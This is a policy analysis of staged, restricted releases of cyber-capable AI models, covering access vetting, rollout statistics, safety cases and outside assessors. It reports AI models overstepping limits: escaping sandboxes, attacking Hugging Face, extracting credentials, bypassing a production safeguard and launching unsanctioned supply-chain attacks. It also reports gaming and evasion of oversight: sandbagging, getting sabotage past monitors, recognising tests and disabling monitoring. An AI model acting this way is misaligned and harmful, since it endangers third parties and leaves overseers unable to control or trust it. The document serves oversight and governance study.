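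Anthropic seems to have understood this. Two months after Glasswing launched, when partners had used Mythos Preview on a large scale, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. It did not cite the partners' good conduct as a reason to release the model to the public. In April, it had set out a plan to get the missing evidence by launching new safeguards on a less dangerous model and improving them there. This is sensible because failures do less harm on such a model, although attackers may put less effort into attacking a model that is less useful to them.

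Glasswing could provide time to repair software, and the value of that time depends on how fast people make the repairs. In April *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that 99% of the flaws the model had found still needed fixing. In June Anthropic said the bottleneck was checking, disclosing and patching flaws, and that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A head start of that length protects the software that people repair and update before it ends, but only postpones the danger for the rest.

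### Shared, stolen and guessed access

Vetting organisations is not enough if other people can get access to the model. A handful of people in a private chat group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg account relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's, and the group guessed the model's online location from details of the company's practices in an earlier leak. About two weeks later, the group reportedly still had access and had been using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

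David Lindner, the head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had chosen around 40 companies, but thousands of people inside them probably had access. Lindner's conclusion that China must already have the model is a guess, but he is right that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. If each of 50 people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing or losing their access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5%. With 2,000 people, it would be about 86% (1 − 0.999^2000).

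Several of the newer rules reduce this risk. A physical key makes a stolen password useless, and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI restricts Red's high-risk tools to approved internet addresses. Google's limit on which employees may use the model reduces the number of people who could leak it. None of these rules stops an approved employee from running a request for a friend. The reported Mythos leak went through a contractor's systems, so the developer also has to secure its own suppliers' access to the model.

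### Are approved users misusing the models?

The developers could largely answer this question from their own records, but they mostly publish the size of their programmes. OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA, and Google and Anthropic give the numbers in the table. There are no figures for refused applications, revoked accounts or abuse by approved users in OpenAI's launch post for Blue and Red, its Daybreak help pages, Google's launch post for Fairwind or Anthropic's two posts on Glasswing. When it released GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI reported more attempts to misuse AI, but the statement, as NDTV relays it, does not separate approved accounts from the rest.

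The number of users a developer removes would be hard to interpret by itself. If a developer admitted 5,000 users and removed 50, it might have admitted people carelessly or monitored them carefully. Outsiders would learn more from knowing how long the 50 had access before anyone noticed, what they obtained in that time, and how many of them had passed every check. Without this information, outsiders have to judge a programme by its rules.

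### Actions that nobody requested

Identity checks address misuse by people, but they don't prevent a model from doing harm on its own while it works for an honest user. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their test environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

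Vetting users could not have prevented the attack, because the user was OpenAI itself. The same could happen to a security firm that runs an agent on its own network with good intentions and full permission. The risk may be greater there, because the firm's model has more hacking skill and refuses fewer requests. When OpenAI launched the two tiers a month later, it acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misalignment (here, a model acting against its user's intentions) as well as from misuse. It said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had played no part in the attack. It advised customers to run agents in isolated environments, define which systems the agents may access, and use an automatic reviewer that can block risky actions.

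OpenAI has since tried to make the model itself stay within its permitted scope. According to The Vanguard USA, the training of GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that in an OpenAI test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, or about 7 breaches in 10,000 runs instead of 551. This is a big improvement, but a heavily used model would still exceed its scope regularly if that rate held in practice. OpenAI ran the test itself, and if the test resembles the training simulation, the model may do worse in unfamiliar situations.

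### Who chooses the defenders?

Restricted access lets a private company decide which defenders get the best tools. In April, about a week after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners, OpenAI widened its own programme. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters at the time that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. OpenAI let anyone apply and verified those who did. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter for security practitioners, noted that by the end of the month OpenAI had limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders.

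Open applications are fairer than invitations, but they still involve selection. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which probably favours large firms and well-known researchers. Freelancers can't apply for Red at all. Location can matter too, since Glasswing's new members in June came from countries friendly to the United States, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. In the invented example above, the checks refused 495 honest applicants and 90 attackers, so about 85% of the people turned away were honest. That happens whenever attackers are rare and the checks are imperfect, and it makes Daybreak's lack of an appeal hard to defend.

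The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers complain Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The 2.0% completion rate supports their complaint, at least for advanced work. How much this disadvantage matters depends on how much less capable the open models are, though an attacker with a weaker model that always complies may well do better than a defender with a stronger one that refuses.

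The developers' best reply is that people outside the programme benefit too. When a Glasswing member repairs Linux or a web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anyone can also use Anthropic's generally available models to review code, look for flaws in their own software and patch known problems, though its filters may interrupt malware analysis or exploit testing. Flynn notes that any Google Cloud customer can use Google's repair tool with publicly available models. This reply works well for shared software but much less well for a small company's own code, which no large partner is going to inspect. Anthropic itself has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

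Faster vetting would bring in more legitimate users, perhaps at some loss of rigour. AppSec Santa hit one of Anthropic's blocks in the morning and had approval by the afternoon. That speed is convenient for an honest researcher, but a few hours may not be enough to establish much about a stranger.

Developers can also give many people one narrow function instead of the whole model. In August Anthropic let customers on its Enterprise plans run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests patches, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A small company with such a plan gets much of what it needs but can't ask the model for a working attack. The remaining risk is that someone scans code others also depend on and keeps the findings to themselves.

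## What can a staged rollout teach before the next stage opens?

A few months without incident among vetted users are weak evidence that a developer's safeguards would hold up with the public. What the developer can learn from each stage of a rollout depends on who has access and how much of their activity it can see.

### From the sandbox to the public

Staging starts long before customers see the model. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

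During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments without live internet access, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. At this point it can measure the model's abilities and the strength of the sandbox, which it tests by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. This isolation failed on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, and got limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

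OpenAI also measures monitorability, how reliably its monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. This matters for every later stage because a lack of detected incidents is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected any that occurred.

Internal deployment shows how the model behaves in real work. Employees can connect it to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and the company's own infrastructure. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long tasks that a limited number of employees had used. It failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. A stage should work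 this way, letting the developer find a problem while few people have access, pause, and test the next model better.

But the stage was not harmless. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that such incidents are like a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who "weren't even passengers".

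Internal deployment can reveal a lot about how a model misbehaves on its own, but little about jailbreaks, because employees rarely try to misuse it. Only external deployment shows how strangers attack the safeguards and how often the filters block honest customers. It also avoids the problem that a model may recognise artificial tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs that GPT-6 Astra knew it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort.

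### Evidence or time?

Developers also release models slowly to give defenders time. In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a dangerous ability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes cheap and widespread. During that period, maintainers can patch software and governments can prepare. Google's "adaptation window" is much the same idea.

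A delay gives defenders time to reduce the harm that would follow if the safeguards failed, but only evidence reduces the doubt about the safeguards themselves. In the earlier example, halving the harm raised the doubt at which full release breaks even from 10% to 20%. If defenders used a delay to halve the harm, the developer could reasonably release the model without being any surer of its safeguards, but it should be able to point to repaired software as its reason.

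Whom to admit to a stage and when to open the next one depend on the stage's purpose. If the purpose is to allow time for fixing important software before wider release, the developer should admit the people who maintain that software and wait until they have fixed enough of it. If the purpose is to test the safeguards, the developer should admit people who will attack them and wait until they have stopped finding serious failures.

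### How much does a clean stage prove?

Suppose a stage passes without a single harmful event. Let p be the chance that any one use leads to severe harm, and assume that the n uses are independent. Then:

chance of no events in n uses = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The chance of a clean stage falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A higher p would make a clean stage even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

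After 100,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the event rate is 3 in 100,000, which still allows 30,000 events in a billion sessions. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the developer can't tell that from this stage. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion clean sessions, or about 82 years at 100,000 sessions a day. A service with 100 million sessions a day would get there in a month, but a release of that size is hardly a limited stage.

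Small stages are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. Over 100,000 sessions, a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions is almost certain to appear, while one that happens once in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing. A stage is therefore likely to show that a filter blocks ordinary programmers or that an agent deletes files, but it is a poor way to rule out a rare catastrophe.

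Even the 3/n bound is too low for deliberate misuse, because it assumes that the developer notices every event. If the monitors catch only a tenth of events, the bound rises tenfold to 300,000 in a billion. The developer usually doesn't know what fraction they catch, because a criminal who gets a working exploit from the model will use it outside the developer's systems.

Some harms also come to light late. OpenAI didn't know about its own agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. With the same lag, the developer would know only about the first six days of a 13-day stage by the time it ended. If use were spread evenly, 100,000 sessions would then count as about 46,000, and the bound would rise to 65,000 in a billion. OpenAI has since tried to shorten the lag in its own training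 and testing by setting a target, in August, of alerting staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This doesn't help with activity that the monitors miss.

The sessions aren't independent either. If 2,000 people account for all 100,000 sessions, the developer has learned about the intentions of only 2,000 people. The bound on the share of users who would cause severe harm is then 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which allows for up to 15,000 such people in a public of 10 million.

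The assumption of a constant rate is the hardest to defend, because attackers adapt. Someone who finds a jailbreak during a small stage may save it for the full release, when the developer has many more accounts to watch. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, thousands of people can use it the same day, and the rate measured during the quiet period no longer applies. For this threat, the time skilled testers need to break the safeguards is probably more informative than any number of sessions without an incident.

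### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and promised to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before release.

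On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment. This was a kind of staging within training, but OpenAI didn't state how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

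On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient. It began the limited release on 3 September, with paying customers due to follow within days. That is too little time to learn much about misuse, so the decision to go ahead with the general release had to rest mainly on tests done before the limited release.

OpenAI staged the advanced cyber functions more cautiously. Forlini reports that the first testers included the US government and companies from OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to extend these functions through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". That is a reasonable aim but hardly a criterion, because it includes no measure or threshold. In November, Blue customers were still getting Astra with its standard safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether the model had failed a test for the next stage or OpenAI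 had changed its plan.

The main test results for Astra and its predecessor point in different directions:

| Test | Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks, by OpenAI | Attempts to get forbidden help with hacking | Refused 59% | Refused 91.5% |
| "Honeypot", by OpenAI | Hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark, in a simulation; safeguards did not intervene | Tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests | No attempts |
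| Coding work, by OpenAI | Simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks | 73 flags for more serious misbehaviour | 34 flags |
| Supply-chain attacks, by UK AISI | Full simulation; cyber classifiers off; nobody asked for an attack | Attacked in 6.3% of runs | Attacked in 29.2% of runs |

OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident for its honeypot test. It told the model to develop exploits and watched whether the model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. The figures therefore describe the model without its production safeguards. Astra's rate of 0% is a big improvement on 56%, but by the rule of three, if OpenAI ran 200 such tests, the result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

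The coding result comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a software security company, gives the counts in the table, which cover 54,218 tasks. The gap between 34 and 73 is unlikely to be chance. Astra's 34 flags still amount to about 630 per million tasks, and some of the incidents were serious. In one, the model extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get around a production safeguard. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

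A halving of flags means a halving of misbehaviour only if the monitors detect it equally well in both models, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information into its written reasoning. If, to use invented figures, the monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 and 85, and most of the improvement would vanish. There is evidence against a drop in detection that large. Forkast reports that Astra is easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone, which would help with incidents like the two above. But OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. It did so in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, so the results don't show that it does this habitually.

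On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. According to Forkast, Astra wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into code repositories. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the source of the rates in the table, reports that the institute tested a pre-release version and that the targets were outside the model's assigned scope.

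This contradicts the general impression from OpenAI's tests, but none of their individual results. Both OpenAI's honeypot and UK AISI's simulation tested the model without full protection, yet the ranking of the two models reversed. Perhaps OpenAI had trained Astra to resist the kind of temptation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that training generalised poorly to other targets. The model may also have recognised one or both tests as artificial. A model may behave better than usual if it recognises a honeypot, but may not hold back if it recognises that a victim is simulated.

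When the released Astra uses tools, OpenAI runs classifiers that check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The UK result shows that these classifiers have more harmful behaviour to catch than OpenAI's own tests suggested, though it doesn't show how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. The institute tested a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have known about the problem before launch, but the public learned of it only after the general release.

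Letting a model work continuously enlarges a release, even if the number of customers stays the same. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card (its published safety documentation) about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A clean record from short sessions would be weak evidence about an agent that runs continuously, as OpenAI had found with its long-running model in July. OpenAI had not published which findings would make it narrow access, so there was no agreed way to tell whether a given finding was bad enough.

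### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic moved from about 50 partner organisations to general release in about two months. When it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it made broader access conditional on building sufficient safeguards. In June it said these safeguards had still not been built, but the same month it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

Anthropic says the way the model handles risky requests had changed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 automatically sends certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with requests that look like attempts to copy its abilities, to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The weaker model cannot complete the dangerous ones. Before release, Anthropic ran internal safety evaluations and had staff and outsiders attack the safeguards.

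This design is sensible because a biologist whose harmless question is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a worse one. The weak point is the decision about which requests to hand over. An attacker who disguises a request well enough gets the full model, the same one that vetted users get as Mythos 5.

Anthropic didn't publish a measure of "sufficient" in April, so nobody outside the company could have predicted whether Fable 5 would appear in June or a year later. Within one month, Anthropic said both that the safeguards didn't exist and that they were ready. This may only mean that it was finishing them, but it also makes it hard to see what evidence was decisive.

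The staging continued after the launch. Each time a developer loosens a filter, it starts a new stage, because the model is exposed to requests that the filter used to stop. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first and expected fewer harmless requests to go to the weaker model over time. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

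A staged rollout gives the developer more evidence of unnecessary blocks than of missed misuse, because customers complain when a filter stops legitimate work, while people who get something dangerous past it keep quiet. A developer that adjusts its filters in response to these reports will therefore tend to loosen them, unless it keeps paying people to look for the failures that nobody reports.

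### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. Developers, businesses and consumers would follow "as soon as possible", starting with paying API users and subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive consumer plan. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that access would expand once Google was convinced the model was robust enough, but Google gave no date.

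The next stage opened 13 days later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*. It was larger than Google had announced. It included subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan, which costs $20 a month in the US, as well as developers and Ultra subscribers, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Free users still did not get Argon, and dpa-AFX's *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026) reports that only Ultra subscribers could use it in Antigravity and AI Studio, two of Google's tools for developers. These limits follow the price of the plan, so they probably have more to do with computing costs and sales than with safeguards.

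*Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Google was using early feedback from the first stage to refine its safeguards before the public launch. But the defenders had Argon without its cyber guardrails, so they could tell Google what the filters should catch but not whether the filters worked. Google had internal and external attack teams to test that.

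Thirteen days is also a short head start for defenders. It may be long enough to find serious flaws and repair some of them, but not for thousands of organisations to install the repairs. Fairwind members did keep a lasting advantage, because their version lacks the public version's guardrails. Google also promised on the day of the wider release to admit hundreds of new partners to the programme, according to The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

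Google had published the order of access and a general standard, robustness, but had not said what result would keep the next stage closed. The phrase "as soon as possible" describes the pace of a rollout but not the conditions for continuing it. The attack teams may well have given Google good reasons to proceed in October, but the first announcement gave outsiders nothing to check those reasons against.

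### A release that did not happen

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. It shelved the plan in late September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Schenck mentions a related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, among the late September releases, so OpenAI seems to have held back one model rather than a whole generation.

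This decision is better evidence that OpenAI's reviews matter than any description of them. OpenAI wanted revenue from its newest model, which gave it a reason to find the results acceptable, but it didn't. The decision also came before the public had access, when stopping is easiest, because customers hadn't built anything on the model and OpenAI had no accounts to close.

The case also shows that internal tests are most useful for problems that occur often and that the developer can observe directly. A few thousand trials can reveal a model exceeding its authorised scope, but the same tests might well miss a rare jailbreak.

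When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it listed staying within the authorised scope among its main training and testing goals. It did not publish how often a model may leave its scope and still pass, or what GPT-6.1 Astra would have to achieve to be reconsidered for release. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Without a published pass mark, if GPT-6.1 Astra is released, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard.

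## How are conditions written, and who can enforce them?

Even with a published pass mark for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders would have to trust OpenAI not to switch to an easier test or repeat the same one until the model passed by chance. A condition is enforceable only if its wording rules out such workarounds before anyone sees the results.

### The parts of a condition

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to offer a cyber model to 2,000 vetted security teams but doubts whether its monitor would detect a customer attacking someone else's systems. The developer could release the model on the condition below, in which "seeded" attempts are fake misuse that a tester plants among ordinary requests.

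| Part | Wording in the example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Does the monitor notice customers who use the model for unauthorised attacks? | The developer presents good results on a different question |
| Use permitted meanwhile | 2,000 vetted teams and no new customers | Access grows while the doubt remains |
| Evidence owed | Results from 400 seeded misuse attempts | The developer offers three quiet months instead |
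| Who collects it | An outside tester, who keeps the attempts secret from the monitoring staff | Staff tune the monitor to the test |
| Pass mark | The monitor catches at least 95% | Each side reads the result as it likes |
| Due date | 1 March | Temporary permission becomes permanent |
| Consequence | Access shrinks to 200 teams on 2 March unless the developer has passed | A missed date leads only to a new date |

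A developer that promised only to "review" access after a failed test could hold the review and change nothing. If access instead shrinks automatically, the developer has to produce evidence to keep its customers. The rule must also cover a missing result, since otherwise a developer that expects to fail could avoid the restriction by never finishing the test. EU medicines regulators attach duties of this kind, with deadlines, to some approvals and call them specific obligations.

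The evidence also has to address the specific doubt about the safeguard. Seeded attempts only measure how well a monitor works while it is running. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the developer in the example sells agents, it should also have to provide evidence that the agents can't switch the monitor off.

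### Passing and failing on the same result

Suppose the monitor catches 388 of the 400 attempts, or 97%. That looks like a pass. But 400 attempts are only a sample, and the true catch rate could be somewhat lower or higher. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson formula, a standard one for percentages, gives the lower end as:

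[p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.97, n = 400 and z = 1.96, the lower bound is about 94.8% and the upper bound is about 98.3%. The monitor therefore passes on the point estimate of 97% but fails on the lower bound. It would have passed on both if it had caught one more attempt.

"At least 95%, with 95% confidence" would also be ambiguous. A simpler textbook formula, 0.97 ± 1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03/400), gives a lower end of 95.3%, which passes. The developer could also argue that only the lower end matters and put the whole 5% allowance for error there, instead of 2.5% at each end, which would raise the Wilson bound to about 95.3%, also a pass. So the condition has to state which number counts and how to calculate it.

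Under the point-estimate rule, outsiders bear the risk that a bad monitor passes by luck. A monitor with a true catch rate of 94% would pass almost one time in four. If the developer could run the test four times and report the best result, that monitor would pass about two times in three, so the condition should also set the number of tries. Under the lower-bound rule, the same monitor would pass less than 1% of the time, but a good monitor with a true rate of 97% would fail more than half the time.

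For severe misuse the lower bound is better, and the developer can reduce its risk of failing by chance by paying for a larger test. With 1,600 attempts, the monitor with a true rate of 97% would pass about 98% of the time. These figures assume the attempts are independent. If the tester based them all on 20 methods of attack, the evidence would be closer to that from a sample of 20.

### Safety cases that change after release

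A release depends on many such conditions together. A monitor that catches 97% of attempts is of little use if nobody acts on its alerts. A safety case is a structured argument that can connect these conditions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a threshold.

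To support this claim, the developer pays a red team (people who attack the safeguards on purpose) to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how many requests each member gets answered in a given time. The developer doesn't ban anyone during the main test, because bans would leave the team less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it adds to each member's record the time they would have lost to bans, using results from a separate team that tries to get around the identity checks. It then estimates whether jailbreaking takes a novice more time than the answers save. For example, if the safeguards take ten weeks to beat and the answers save six, most novices gain nothing.

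After release, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, and the developer updates its estimate of the risk. The developer must repair the safeguards or restrict access before the risk passes T. The example allows one month for this, a period Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. The developer therefore compares T with the highest risk it could face a month from now if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

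Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 100, the risk today is at most 60, and a month without working safeguards could add 30. The forecast is 90, so access can continue. If a new jailbreak raises today's risk to 75, the forecast becomes 105 and the developer has to act at once, although the risk is still well below T. This kind of trigger is good because it leaves time to respond.

The monitor test from the earlier example could be one of the supporting claims. If the monitor failed the test, the claims that depend on it would lose their support, and the developer would have to narrow the release or find other evidence. Researchers call a safety case "dynamic" if the developer keeps updating it with new results.

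Clymer and colleagues cover only novices who follow one route to harm, and count only attempts that take more than two weeks. A one-month grace period may be acceptable for such slow projects, but is far too long for a cyberattack that takes an afternoon. They also assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, which is doubtful for a model like GPT-6 Astra that often seems to recognise tests.

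OpenAI's commitments under EU rules include a weaker form of updating. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will reassess at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. However, permission doesn't lapse if a six-month review goes badly. Six months is also a long time in this industry, since Anthropic went from a restricted preview to the public release of a comparable model in about two months.

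### Who can hold a developer to a condition?

| Who | What they can do | Legal or voluntary | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Hold back, narrow or withdraw a model | Mostly voluntary | Yes |
| Outside assessors | Test models, report to the developer's board and publish | Voluntary | Agreements signed in November, no findings yet |
| US federal government | Ask for tests and limits before release | Voluntary under the June order | Yes, for GPT-5.6 Sol |
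| State of California | Sue for court orders and money | Legal | Yes, but the case is undecided |
| European Commission | Demand information, evaluate models, require restrictions or a recall, and impose fines | Legal | No publicly known restriction or fine |

The developer can act fastest because it runs the servers, and it sometimes does, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a developer can also waive or rewrite its own conditions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI rewrote its safety rules. The new rules may well be an improvement, but OpenAI didn't need anyone's agreement to change them.

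State law makes some of these promises easier to enforce. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, and it allows civil penalties, according to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way*. It is milder than a 2024 bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have required safety testing before release and a way to shut models off. OpenAI said in May that its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Conditions that appear only in the framework are probably harder to enforce.

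OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Its chief global affairs officer made the proposal in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

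According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the team will also check whether anyone could detect such attempts in the models' reasoning.

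Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. They get access to a handful of models, the models' raw reasoning, records of earlier tests and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

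Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which normally include any model awaiting release. If Transluce found that such a model failed a condition, it could not tell the public before the release. The assessors can't stop a release themselves, but their complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they can warn people who oversee the company.

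Critics soon compared the terms with Altman's promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

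Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the facts support much of the objection. For example, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme breaks the promise of employee-level access.

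Developers have reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists risks such as model theft, stolen credentials and accidental leaks. The danger is real, since the reported Mythos leak went through a contractor. But these risks are a better reason for secure rooms and background checks than for a list of approved interviewees.

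The pilots also give assessors more time than earlier outside reviews did. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. With six weeks or four months, assessors can do more of the work themselves and follow up on unexpected findings.

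Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of evaluator access that a condition could specify. At the lowest level, evaluators can only query the model and read its answers. At the middle level, they see some of its internal workings and substantial technical information, and at the highest they can examine and retrain the model. Deeper access should help evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities. A condition that requires "an independent assessment" without stating the level of access and the time allowed could lead to a very weak test.

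### Washington's request

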